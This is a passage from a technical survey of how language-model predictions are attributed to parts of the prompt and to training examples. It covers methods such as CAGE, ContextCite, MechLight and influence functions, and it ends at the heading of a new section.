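Liaw and colleagues propose a method in which the number of model runs does not grow with the length of the prompt. Instead of deleting tokens, they give each one a parameter w that gradually reduces the attention it receives. At w = 0 the token is fully present, and at w = 1 the model ignores it. They then write the output as a Taylor series, a sum of terms in w, w² and higher powers.

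The gradient supplies the first term for all tokens at once, but the first term alone may be inaccurate. In the scorer S = 2F − 3N²F from the discussion of integrated gradients, with both words present, removing a fraction w of "not" makes N = 1 − w and the score −1 + 6w − 3w². When "not" is removed completely, the first term gives an increase of 6, which the second reduces to the correct value of 3. Calculating every higher term for a real model would be impractical, so Liaw and colleagues estimate them for all tokens together by measuring how the gradient changes in random directions.

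The number of runs needed for an error of size ε is proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε, so halving the error roughly doubles the number of runs. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method using the same kind of measurements can do substantially better. Their guarantee requires **stability**, which means the higher terms shrink quickly enough. Each run also takes more computation than an ordinary one because it calculates derivatives.

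The evidence from real models is still limited. The experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and one prompt with 12 paragraphs, only one of which contained the answer. The terms did shrink over the four orders measured. Liaw and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that removing each paragraph in turn might have been faster.

Another way to reduce computation is to explain a simpler predictor. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores context tokens for a single response token, such as a name or a year. It stores each context token with an embedding of the words before it. To explain a response token, it finds the stored tokens whose preceding words are most similar to those before the response token, and predicts the next token by a vote among them. Computing exact Shapley values for this vote takes time proportional to the square of the number of tokens, rather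 than exponential time.

Xiao and colleagues report that TokenShapley was 11% to 23% more accurate than earlier methods on two datasets. However, its values explain the vote, not the language model's own calculation. A context token can receive a positive score only if it is identical to the response token, so "black" could not receive credit for "noir" in the translation example.

### Following influence through the model's own words

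When ContextCite explains a late sentence in a response, it can miss influence that passed through earlier sentences. Suppose the input includes a passage that places a club's headquarters in Ankara. The model first repeats this, then adds that the club is based in Turkey's capital. Removing the passage may barely affect the second sentence, because the first still contains "Ankara".

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE. It can use scores from any attribution method that explains one generated token or sentence at a time:

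1. For each generated sentence, score all the prompt sentences and all the earlier generated sentences.
2. Replace negative scores with 0, and divide the rest by their sum so that they add up to 1. The results are the direct influences.
3. Multiply the influences along every path that leads from a prompt sentence to the sentence being explained, and add up the paths.

For example, suppose a prompt contains the sentences "A box holds 6 eggs", "Ana buys 3 boxes" and "She breaks 2 eggs". The model writes "Ana buys 18 eggs", then "16 eggs are left". The numbers in this table are invented:

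| Prompt sentence | Direct influence on "18 eggs" | Direct influence on "16 eggs" | Total influence on "16 eggs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A box holds 6 eggs | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Ana buys 3 boxes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| She breaks 2 eggs | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The sentence "Ana buys 18 eggs" has a direct influence of 0.6 on the final answer. An explanation based only on direct influence from the prompt would highlight the broken eggs and omit the number of eggs bought.

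If the matrix A contains all the direct influences, the total influences are

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. A covers direct influence, A² covers influence through one intermediate sentence, and so on.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic problems with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the necessary sentences. They counted a necessary sentence as covered if it received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. The table shows the average proportion of these sentences covered for two of the five underlying methods.

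| Method | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence removal, direct influence only | 0.237 | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.230 |
| Sentence removal with CAGE | 0.420 | 0.437 | 0.442 | 0.425 |
| Integrated gradients, direct influence only | 0.551 | 0.160 | 0.382 | 0.582 |
| Integrated gradients with CAGE | 0.635 | 0.151 | 0.414 | 0.580 |

CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. The paper's abstract presents the 40% as a gain in faithfulness, but it comes from this coverage test. The test assumes that the model relies about equally on every necessary sentence, which may not be true.

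To test faithfulness, Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in the main results. Its average gain was 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on two other datasets, one of multi-step questions and one in which the model must repeat facts from the prompt. Walker and Ewetz did not compare CAGE with ContextCite.

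Both rules in step 2 also leave out information. A prompt sentence that made the output less likely gets no score. Because the shares of the prompt sentences always add up to 1, CAGE attributes the whole output to the prompt even if the model answered from memory. But Walker and Ewetz found that relaxing either rule made the explanations considerably worse.

### Testing whether highlights reveal the use of context

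The tests of ContextCite and CAGE remove text, so they share the weaknesses of all removal tests. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) instead built cases in which the answer indicates what the model used. The paper appeared in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026.

One question asks where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. Without any context, the model answers "Newport". The framework then adds one or two passages that contain other answers:

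| Scenario | Passages | Possible answers from the context |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | One that contradicts the model's memory | "Ankara" |
| Irrelevant | One about a different organisation | "Santiago" |
| Double-conflicting | Two that contradict the model's memory | "Ankara", "Calgary" |
| Mixed | One irrelevant and one conflicting | "Santiago", "Ankara" |

If the model now answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage that says so. A good explanation should score that passage higher than when the model answers from memory.

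The opposite inference is less reliable. In this example, "Newport" also appears in the question and in one of the passages, so the model might have copied the word instead of remembering it.

Sun and colleagues tested five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (GPT2-XL, two Pythia models and two Qwen2.5 models) on four datasets. They compared these methods:

- **Feature ablation**, which is leave-one-out with a padding token in place of each removed token.
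- **Integrated gradients**, with 10 steps and padding tokens as the baseline.
- **Attention**, using the most influential head in the last layer.
- **MechLight**, their own method. It searches all layers for the attention head that does most to favour the model's answer over a rival answer, then uses that head's attention weights as scores.

In one test, Sun and colleagues used only the five highest scores in each passage and measured how much they reduced the uncertainty about where the answer came from. A reduction of 100% would mean that the scores always identify the source, and 0% would mean that they don't help.

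None of the four methods removed more than about a quarter of the uncertainty. With one conflicting passage, feature ablation reduced it by about 19.8%, MechLight by about 16.5%, and integrated gradients and attention by about 9% each. With two passages, where the question was which one the model had used, MechLight reduced it by 24.9% and feature ablation by 17.9%, while integrated gradients and attention again did worse.

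All four methods were also biased by passage position when the context was long. Feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to score the later passage higher, while attention and MechLight scored the earlier one higher. This pattern persisted when Sun and colleagues swapped the passages, so it was caused by position, not content. Someone comparing two retrieved documents should therefore run the analysis with the documents in both orders.

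MechLight did best overall, but the user must supply a rival answer in advance, which is easy in a designed test but often impossible with an open-ended response. Integrated gradients did poorly, perhaps partly because it was run with only half the minimum number of steps that Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed.

### Why faithful highlights can still fail this test

Sun and colleagues were surprised that integrated gradients and attention did so poorly here, because both had scored well on standard faithfulness tests. They also saw signs that the two kinds of test are related, since feature ablation, which is often among the most faithful methods, did fairly well. A method with a high faithfulness score may therefore still fail to show where an answer came from.

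A likely reason is that the two tests measure different things. A faithfulness test checks whether the highlighted tokens affect the answer, while the context test checks whether the scores differ when the answer comes from another source. Some tokens matter in both cases. For example, the model needs the club's name both to find the right passage and to remember the right fact. A highlight on the name would pass a removal test but would not show whether the model used the passage or its memory.

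Averages can also hide errors. A method that always favours the later passage is right when the model uses that passage, so it could do better than random scores on average and still mislead the reader whenever the model uses the earlier one.

### What is possible with closed models

An analyst with only API access to a model cannot use integrated gradients, attention, MechLight or the sketching method. The remaining options depend on what the API returns.

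ContextCite works without changes on an API that returns the probability of text supplied by the user. CAGE also works if its underlying scores come from removing sentences. An API that gives probabilities only for newly generated tokens is less useful, because the model may not generate the original statement again after part of the context is removed.

If the API returns only text, an analyst can still remove a passage and ask the question again. For short answers, counting is enough. The analyst might ask 20 times with the passage and 20 times without it, and compare how often the answer is "Ankara". A share of 50% based on 20 answers has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the analyst won't be able to detect small effects. Longer responses rarely repeat word for word, so the analyst has to compare their meaning, as in the methods of Naudot and colleagues and Rauba and colleagues.

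*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* proposes a way to explain a closed model's responses without repeated calls to its API. The method first collects many prompts and responses from the model. One network learns to tell real prompt-response pairs from mismatched ones, and a second learns to select the prompt sentences that fit a given part of the response. After training, the method can explain new responses without calling the closed model.

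The paper describes the result as observational rather than causal. The networks learn which sentences usually go together, so they may select a relevant sentence that the model ignored. If two passages state the answer, the networks have no direct evidence of which one the model used.

Changing a fact in the prompt gives more direct evidence and needs only the model's input and output text. If an analyst replaces "Ankara" with "Calgary" in one passage and the answer changes to match, the model must have used that passage. If the answer stays the same, the model may have used another passage or its memory. The analyst can check by changing the other passages in turn.

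## How does this differ from tracing a prediction to training data?

If a model's answer stays the same after every change to its prompt, it probably comes from something the model learned in training. Highlighting words in the prompt cannot show where the model learned it. Training-data attribution looks for the training examples behind a prediction.

### Two questions about one prediction

In a test-based explanation, an analyst takes the finished model as given and finds which parts of one input affected its prediction. Training-data attribution instead keeps the input fixed and finds which training examples made the model respond to it as it does.

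| | Test-based explanation | Training-data attribution |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The words of the test input | The training examples |
| What stays fixed | The model's parameters | The test input |
| Result | One score per token or span | One score per training example |
| Access required | For some methods, only the model's output | Usually the parameters and the training data |
| Cost for one prediction | From two runs to many thousands | Usually at least one gradient for every training example |
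| Who can act on the result | Anyone who can change the input | Anyone who can change the training data |

If a model misclassifies a film review, the review's writer can use a highlight to reword it. A list of influential training reviews is of little use to the writer, but it may help the developer find a mislabeled one. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) make a similar point about debugging in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. Highlights may show a developer which words mattered to the prediction, but not why they mattered.

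### How an influence function works

The direct way to measure the effect of a training example is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the two models. Doing this for every example would take one training run per example. An **influence function** estimates the result without retraining. The technique comes from statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) applied it to neural networks.

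Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ; θ), where L measures the model's error on training example zᵢ and n is the number of examples. Suppose one example z receives a small extra weight ε. The parameters then shift at the rate

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ).

The gradient ∇L measures how much the loss on the example changes as each parameter changes. H is the **Hessian**, a table of the loss's second derivatives, averaged over all training examples. It measures how sharply the average loss curves, and so how quickly that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values.

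Removing z takes away its share of the average, which means setting ε to −1/n. For a test input x, the estimated change in the prediction score S is therefore

(1/n) · ∇S(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ).

In a small example, a model learns one number, the weight w of the word "fascinating". It trains on three reviews that each consist only of that word, with target scores of 3, 2 and 1. The loss for a review with target t is ½(w − t)², so the best weight is the average of the targets, w = 2.

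The model returns a score of 2 for the text "fascinating" and 0 for the empty text, so the test-based method says that "fascinating" contributed 2. The influence function instead scores each training review. Each review's gradient is w − t, and the Hessian is 1.

| Target of the removed review | Gradient | Estimated change in w | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | −1/3 | −1/2 |
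| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +1 | +1/3 | +1/2 |

The review with target 3 pulls the weight up, so removing it lowers the score. The estimates add up to 0, as they always do when the parameters exactly minimise the average loss. So influence scores do not divide the 2 among the reviews the way Shapley values divide a prediction score among words. An influence score of 0 does not mean that a review taught the model nothing, since the review with target 2 would have produced the same weight on its own.

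### Why the estimate differs from retraining

Without the review scored 3, the average of the remaining targets is 1.5. The weight therefore falls by 1/2, but the influence function predicts a fall of only 1/3.

The exact change in the weight for any ε is ε/(1 + ε). The influence function approximates this curve by its tangent at ε = 0, which gives a change of ε. For ε = −1/3, the estimate is −1/3 and the exact change is −1/2. The estimate is too small in magnitude because it uses the curvature of the loss on all three reviews. Removing one reduces the curvature from 1 to 2/3, so the weight moves further, by (1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 1/2.

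In this model, the real effect of removing one review is n/(n − 1) times the estimate, which is 1.5 times for three reviews but only 1.0001 times for 10,000. Even with many reviews, the error becomes large if many are removed at once. Removing half of them has twice the effect given by the sum of the estimates.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, used influence functions to estimate the effects of removing groups of training examples from real datasets. The estimates had large errors but correlated surprisingly well with the actual effects, so they were still useful for ranking groups. The paper also showed mathematically that this correlation need not hold in general.

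The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, with positive curvature in every direction. Developers often stop training a neural network before it reaches a minimum, and its curvature can be zero or negative in some directions. Analysts usually add a constant, called damping, to the Hessian so that they can invert it.

### Influence functions and word saliency compared

Han and colleagues tested whether influence functions work for BERT and whether they agree with highlights. They used two tasks:

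- **Sentiment:** they trained the model on 10,000 examples from SST-2, a set of short film-review texts, and explained its predictions for 50 others.
- **Inference:** the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained it on 10,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset and explained its predictions for 30 pairs from HANS, a test set in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first.

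The highlights came from gradient times input, with the sign kept.

They first checked the influence scores by retraining. For each test input, they removed 10% of the training examples and measured the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, over five random starting values.

| Training examples removed | Sentiment | Inference |
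|---|---|---|
| Most supporting | −6.00 | −11.62 |
| Most opposing | +0.17 | +2.01 |
| Influence closest to zero | −1.30 | +1.01 |
| Random | −1.67 | +0.13 |

Random removal is the right comparison because training on less data can itself change the model's confidence. Compared with random removal, removing the supporting examples lowered confidence in both tasks, and removing the opposing examples raised it by nearly two points. The scores therefore separated helpful from harmful groups of 1,000 examples, but the test does not show whether any single example's score was accurate.

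To compare the two kinds of explanation, Han and colleagues found the word with the highest saliency score in each test input and looked for it in the training data. In the sentiment task, training examples with the same label that contained this word tended to have more influence than examples containing other words from the input. In the inference task, they tended to have less influence.

They also removed one word from the test input and recalculated the influence scores. The table shows how many of the ten most influential training examples remained in the top ten on average.

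| Word removed from the test input | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive saliency | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Median saliency | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Most negative saliency | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Han and colleagues expected that removing the most positive word would change the list most, because it should weaken the prediction most. This happened for sentiment but not for inference. They concluded that the two methods are consistent for sentiment but may explain an inference very differently.

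The disagreement is smaller than this suggests, because in both tasks, removing a word with a strongly positive or negative score changed the list more than removing a word with a median score. Even for inference, then, the size of the saliency score was somewhat informative, and only its sign failed to match. The mismatch may also have come from inaccurate highlights, since gradient times input later missed many of the planted shortcuts in tests on BERT.

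### Patterns in the training data

The two methods differ more clearly in the patterns they can reveal. In one HANS pair, the model correctly predicted that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". The training pairs that most supported this prediction were on unrelated topics. One contained "Because you're having fun" twice, and another paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price".

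These pairs share **lexical overlap**, meaning that the same words occur in both sentences. The model may therefore have relied on overlap instead of the grammar of the passive voice. Highlighting single words cannot show this relation between two sentences. Highlighting pairs of tokens or spans could in principle, but Han and colleagues did not test this.

To measure the pattern, they plotted the overlap in each training pair against its influence and fitted a quadratic curve. If both the most supporting and the most opposing pairs have high overlap, the curve is U-shaped and its quadratic coefficient is positive. The table gives average coefficients, multiplied by 1,000.

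| Test pairs | Lexical overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, labeled as "follows" | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| The same pairs with "not" added to the second sentence | 0.53 | 0.27 |

After the change, training pairs with negation became more influential and overlap mattered much less. Han and colleagues interpret this as two patterns competing. On 50 ordinary MNLI pairs, the coefficient for overlap was only 0.65, so the model seems to depend on overlap less in natural text than in HANS.

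The coefficient was almost the same whether the model predicted that a HANS sentence follows (3.28) or does not follow (3.30). From the predictions alone, a developer might think the model had ignored overlap when it predicted "does not follow". But this pattern among influential examples does not prove that the model used overlap; Han and colleagues call it a necessary but not a sufficient condition.

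### Is a simple search good enough?

Han and colleagues took about ten minutes on a graphics processor to compute the influence of 10,000 training examples on one test input. The main obstacle is the Hessian, a matrix with an entry for every pair of parameters. For BERT, it would take up about 12 petabytes, so analysts have to approximate its effect.

Another approach, which needs much less computation, is to search for training examples that resemble the test input. The developer stores the model's internal representation of each training example and retrieves the nearest ones. Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues compared this with influence functions in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021), using BERT and the same two training datasets. They removed the 500 highest-ranked training examples, retrained the model and measured the change in the probability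 of the original prediction. They also measured how much lexical overlap the top-ranked example had when the model wrongly predicted that a HANS sentence follows.

| Ranking method | Sentiment: change in probability | Inference: change in probability | Overlap in the top example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.021 | −0.029 | 0.40 |
| Similarity (Euclidean distance) | −0.540 | −0.266 | 0.56 |
| Influence function | −0.526 | −0.407 | 0.43 |
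| Normalised influence function | −0.537 | −0.347 | 0.55 |

The similarity search did about as well as the influence function on sentiment and worse on inference. It was better at finding overlap, where the plain influence function was barely better than chance. Plain influence scores tended to favour the same high-loss training examples whatever the test input. Normalising the gradients corrects this.

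These results cast some doubt on using plain influence functions to find artefacts. However, Pezeshkpour and colleagues calculated influence only for the last layer of BERT in these tests, while Han and colleagues had trained the last four transformer layers as well. Similar examples also need not be influential, because a search can find reviews that resemble the test input even if the model learned nothing from them.

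Similarity search is much faster than calculating influence. An influence calculation over the top five layers took about five minutes per test input, and one over the last layer took less than 0.01 seconds. The similarity search took less than 0.0001 seconds. Sun and colleagues describe a method that combines the two approaches. It first narrows the training set to the nearest neighbours, then computes influence only for those. Together with other shortcuts, this made the influence calculation 80 times faster.

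### From a salient word to its training examples

The hybrid method in *Pair the Dots* traces a salient word back to the training data in three steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the prediction score for each word of the test input, and choose the word with the highest saliency score.
2. Use an influence function to estimate how each training example affects that saliency score, instead of the prediction.
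3. Replace each word of an influential training example with an "unknown" token and see how the influence changes, which shows which training word was responsible.

If g is the saliency score of the chosen word, the influence of training example z on it is

−∇g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ).

Suppose a model adds one weight for "fascinating" and another for "plot", both learned from one-word reviews. For the text "fascinating plot", an ordinary influence function scores both kinds of review. The hybrid method scores only the "fascinating" reviews, because the slope for "fascinating" depends only on that word's own weight.

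For the test sentence "i loved it!", the method selected "loved" and found training sentences such as "i loved this film". One of the two models tested, a tree-shaped LSTM, also relied on a sentence about "an ideal love story", where "love" names a type of story rather than an opinion. None of the top five examples for BERT, the other model, had this mismatch.

The method can also help explain errors. One model mislabeled a sentence that called low expectations "the best way" to enjoy a film, because it relied on the word "best". The training examples that influenced this prediction included "another best of the year selection", where the word is praise. A developer could add reviews to the training data in which "best" is neutral.

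The paper tested whether the influence scores can be used to change the model. Replacing words with synonyms in one training review for each test review, then retraining, reduced accuracy on IMDb from 93.2% to 68.1%. However, IMDb has 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews, so one change per test review can alter a large part of the training data. Without a comparison to random synonym changes, it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the influence scores. Adding altered copies to correct errors improved accuracy by about one point.

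The method's first step is also weak because it scores each word by adding up its slopes. This ranks words in the same order as averaging the slopes, which did poorly for BERT on planted shortcuts. If the method selects the wrong word, the training examples it finds explain the wrong thing.

*On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea from single words to spans. The method masks a span in a training text and a span in the test text, and calculates how the first affects the importance of the second. One test on customer reviews measured what share of the ten highest-ranked training examples had the same sentiment label as the test input. With influence functions, comparing spans raised this share from 21.6% to 65.4%. A variant that avoids the Hessian reached 78.0% and was much faster than the influence functions, which took about 20 minutes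 per test input.

A shared label is weak evidence that a training example influenced a prediction, since a model can also learn from examples with the opposite label. When Zhang and colleagues removed the top-ranked examples and retrained the model, no method was clearly best.

### When the model already knows what a passage says

Test-based methods can mislead when the prompt repeats something from the training data. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a passage from the documentation of pandas, a software library. The passage correctly states that the command df.append() works in version 1. If the model learned this in training, removing the passage barely changes its answer, so the passage scores near zero even though it supports the answer.

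Suppose two models read the same passage and both give the correct answer a probability of 0.92. Without the passage, the model that had not learned the fact might give the answer a probability of 0.05, so the log-probability falls by 2.91. The model that had learned it might still give 0.90, a fall of only 0.02.

To study this under controlled conditions, Trinh and colleagues built a dataset of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity:

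1. They took two collections of documents, trained the model further on one of them and kept the other out of this training.
2. For each question, they selected three relevant passages from each collection and mixed them into one context.
3. They calculated attribution scores for the original model and the further-trained model.
4. They compared how the two sets of scores ranked the passages.

ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM were tested on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. TracLLM searches long contexts by removing parts of them.

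Agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. If each method ranks six passages, two random orders would score about 0.3 on average, so the least stable methods were hardly more consistent than chance. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM all depend on the probability of the response, and they generally fell after the extra training. TokenShapley's scores changed little because it compares the model's internal representations instead.

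Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should give a passage the same importance whether or not the model already knows its content. But that depends on what the score is meant to show. A score near zero is wrong if the question is whether the passage supports the answer, but it may be right if the question is whether this model needed the passage. The instability in scores could also have other causes, since further training can change how a model reads any passage, and some passages may have taught it nothing.

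In a second test, Trinh and colleagues checked whether the scores reveal where the model's knowledge came from. They used only questions that the model could answer without context after the extra training but not before it. They converted each method's scores into a guess about whether a passage came from the training collection. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for random guessing.

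This failure is unsurprising, because a low score can mean either that the model already knows the content or that the passage is irrelevant. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, the conversion labeled every passage with a below-average score as known, so it could not separate the two. A passage can also score low because it is redundant with others. In the original Qwen3 32B, the passage that ContextCite ranked first provided 57% of the full context's accuracy gain on its own, but removing it from the full context reduced that gain by only 7%.

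The usual removal tests do not detect the problem, because they measure the same changes in probability as the scores do. On a set of general questions, ContextCite's scores for Llama 3 8B predicted the effects of removals with a score of 0.97 out of 1. On the cybersecurity questions, its ranking agreement for the same model was 0.42.

A user can investigate a passage's low score by asking the model the question without any context. If the model answers correctly, it probably learned the fact in training, and the low score is no reason to discard the passage as evidence. If it answers incorrectly, the low score suggests that the passage is irrelevant or that another passage contains the same information.

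### Training-data attribution for large language models

Once a user finds that an answer came from training, the next step would be to identify the documents behind it. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) call this "a fundamental open problem" in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. Their method reverses the usual procedure by adjusting the model slightly towards and away from a generated text, then measuring which training texts the model predicts better or worse as a result.

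Methods that trace a prediction to training data are hard to test because retraining a model takes so much computation. As *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) explains, a rigorous test would remove training examples and retrain the model, so researchers also judge the methods' scores by how useful they are for other tasks, such as selecting good training data.

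Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, retrained smaller models to obtain stronger evidence. They used versions of GPT-2 trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each grammatical rule, and for a set of facts, they proceeded as follows:

1. Find the training sentences that contain the rule or fact.
2. Train one model on all the data and another without those sentences.
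3. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong, since the removed sentences must have made the difference.
4. Check whether influence functions rank those sentences highest.

One rule concerns reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" rather than "The boy hurt herself". The ranking used the difference between a sentence's influence on the correct version and on the incorrect one. The table shows the highest share of relevant sentences in the top ten for the models trained on the most data.

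| What the model learned | Relevant sentences in the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negation | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% |
| Facts, from a general collection of texts | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% |

The best Hessian approximation depended on the task, but K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer, was the most consistent. A keyword search called BM25 found the sentences with reflexive pronouns every time and matched the best influence function on word order in questions, but it did worse on the other tasks.

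Many of the remaining sentences in the top ten were related to the rule. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could provide indirect support. But Sindlinger and colleagues judged this from the similarity of the sentences and did not retrain the models without those sentences.

Facts were harder to trace. For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, only 19% of the top ten sentences in the Wikipedia experiment mentioned both names, while 66% mentioned only one. The method may have picked the wrong sentences, or the model may have learned these facts from sentences with one name, which are much more common, rather than from sentences that state the fact.

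Sindlinger and colleagues summarise similar results for larger models. Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied models of 7 and 35 billion parameters and found that the 500 most influential documents included ones supporting the fact in only 30% to 55% of cases. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that keyword search was better than their influence method at retrieving texts that state a fact.

Several other papers question the accuracy of the estimates. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites findings that influence functions are unstable and inaccurate for larger networks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data. Even an exact calculation of an example's effect can give a different result when the same model is retrained with different random choices.

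Researchers are nevertheless extending these methods. *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents a software library for using them on large models, and *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces components inside a model, rather than its outputs, to the training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive value of these methods is explanation. The examples that most influenced a model may not be the ones it should learn from next, but developers can still benefit from finding out why those examples mattered.

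Sindlinger and colleagues warn that acting on a wrong attribution could lead to unfair payments to creators, misplaced blame or the removal of harmless data. Before acting on the scores, a developer should test them by retraining a smaller model without the suspected data. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used this approach, training 270 versions of a 67-million-parameter model with different groups of data removed. The paper cites evidence that data tends to affect small and large models in similar ways, but notes that its influence scores do not necessarily predict how large the effect of removal will be.

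## What can an end user be shown?

Developers can work with tables of attribution scores and lists of influential training examples, but a customer or patient needs something simpler. In their 2021 review, Sun and colleagues claim that test-based methods give end users "useful and intuitive information" even if they have no background in AI. They expect heatmaps to provide much of this information, and say that users can easily understand a decision by examining the most salient words.

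A user needs no technical knowledge to find a coloured word in a text, so the claim is reasonable when limited to where to look. Understanding why the word mattered is harder and depends on what else the user sees.

### Heatmaps and excerpts

A heatmap keeps the whole text and colours each word by its attribution score. Rauba and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts that ask a language model for legal advice. In one, the answer depends mainly on the alleged crime, while in the other it also depends on the person's name, which should make no difference. Because the whole prompt is visible, a reader can notice a problem like this without having suspected it.

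The shading can also make a word with almost no effect look decisive if the highest score always gets the darkest colour. In the medical prompt from Rauba and colleagues, for example, a heatmap would emphasise five words that had no statistically significant effect. A legend should therefore show the size of the effect, and words that support the prediction should have a different colour from words that count against it.

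An excerpt shows only the selected words. The 2021 review describes a person who has a passage about meteorology and wants to know what causes precipitation to fall. With the excerpt "falls under gravity", they can check the answer "gravity" without reading the rest. Excerpts save time with long documents, but they can leave out a qualification in the next sentence. A link to the full text reduces this risk.

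### Links and paired phrases

A chatbot that answers from documents can link each sentence of its answer to a source passage. Suppose a tenant uploads a lease and asks how much notice she has to give. The chatbot writes "You must give two months' notice" and links to clause 14. If clause 14 sets the notice period for the landlord, the tenant can see that the answer is wrong.

This works if the link comes from context attribution, whereas a search for supporting text might link to a different clause or find none. The interface should state which kind of link it provides, because many readers will assume any link means the source supports the sentence.

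Paired phrases suit questions that require a comparison. For example, a fact-checking model might receive the claim "Vitamin D prevents colds" and reports of two trials. The display could connect "fewer colds in the vitamin group" in one report with "no difference between the groups" in the other, and label the pair as a conflict. A heatmap might colour both phrases the same, leaving the reader to notice the contradiction. Attribution scores can identify the pair, but a separate step is needed to decide whether the phrases agree or conflict.

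### Turning highlights into a written explanation

A written explanation can give the reason for a prediction as well as the words that drove it. But if the model writes freely, the reason it gives may have had nothing to do with the prediction. Two recent methods, G-TEx and CLUE, try to prevent this by supplying the highlights to the model that writes the explanation.

G-TEx comes from Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*. In one of their tasks, the model reads that a woman is asleep at home and that a woman is giving a shushing sign to a camera. It should answer "Contradiction" and explain that she cannot do both at once. The method has four steps:

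1. Train a model to predict only the answer.
2. Use its attention weights to find the most important tokens, token pairs or span pairs.
3. Build a graph in which each token is a point, and connect the highlighted tokens.
4. Add a layer that uses this graph to a second copy of the model, and train this copy to write both the answer and the explanation.

The added layer, a graph neural network, updates each token's list of numbers h. In the main version the rule is

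h′ = σ(W · [h, m]),

where m is the average of the lists of the connected tokens, [h, m] places the two lists end to end, W contains weights learned in training, and σ is a fixed curved function. In the running example, a connection between "not" and "fascinating" would mix information about each word into the other before the model writes anything.

To test the explanations, Yuan and colleagues made 16 altered versions of each input by inserting random adjectives. If an adjective changed the model's answer, the new explanation should mention it. They counted a text as unfaithful if the explanation left out such an adjective in at least one altered version. The table gives the percentage of all texts counted as unfaithful for two fairly small language models, T5-large and BART-large. In the ComVE dataset, the model has to pick which of two statements contradicts common sense.

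| Highlights supplied | T5: e-SNLI | T5: ComVE | BART: e-SNLI | BART: ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.68 | 68.96 | 22.52 | 70.50 |
| Single tokens | 11.07 | 57.48 | 14.75 | 58.32 |
| Token pairs | 11.00 | 76.94 | 15.68 | 68.08 |
| Span pairs | 10.08 | 76.39 | 14.64 | 63.76 |

All three types of highlight helped on e-SNLI, where the model compares two sentences. On ComVE, token pairs and span pairs made T5 worse. Yuan and colleagues point out that every ComVE input begins with the same question, so links between the question and the statements give little information. On a third dataset, ECQA, every BART explanation failed the test, with or without highlights.

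The largest improvement, 12.18 percentage points for BART on ComVE, comes mostly from answers changing less often, not from better explanations. A text can fail only if an inserted adjective changes the answer, which happened in about 77% of texts without highlights and 66% with them. Among texts where the answer changed, the failure rate fell from 91.09% to 87.91%. If answers had changed as often with highlights as without them, the improvement would have been about 2.5 points. The gain for T5 on e-SNLI is more convincing because the failure rate among changed answers fell from 47.70% to 33.83% with single tokens.

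The design also has a gap, because the highlights explain the first model's answer while the user sees the second model's. The two models may rely on different words even when their answers agree.

### Explaining why a model is unsure

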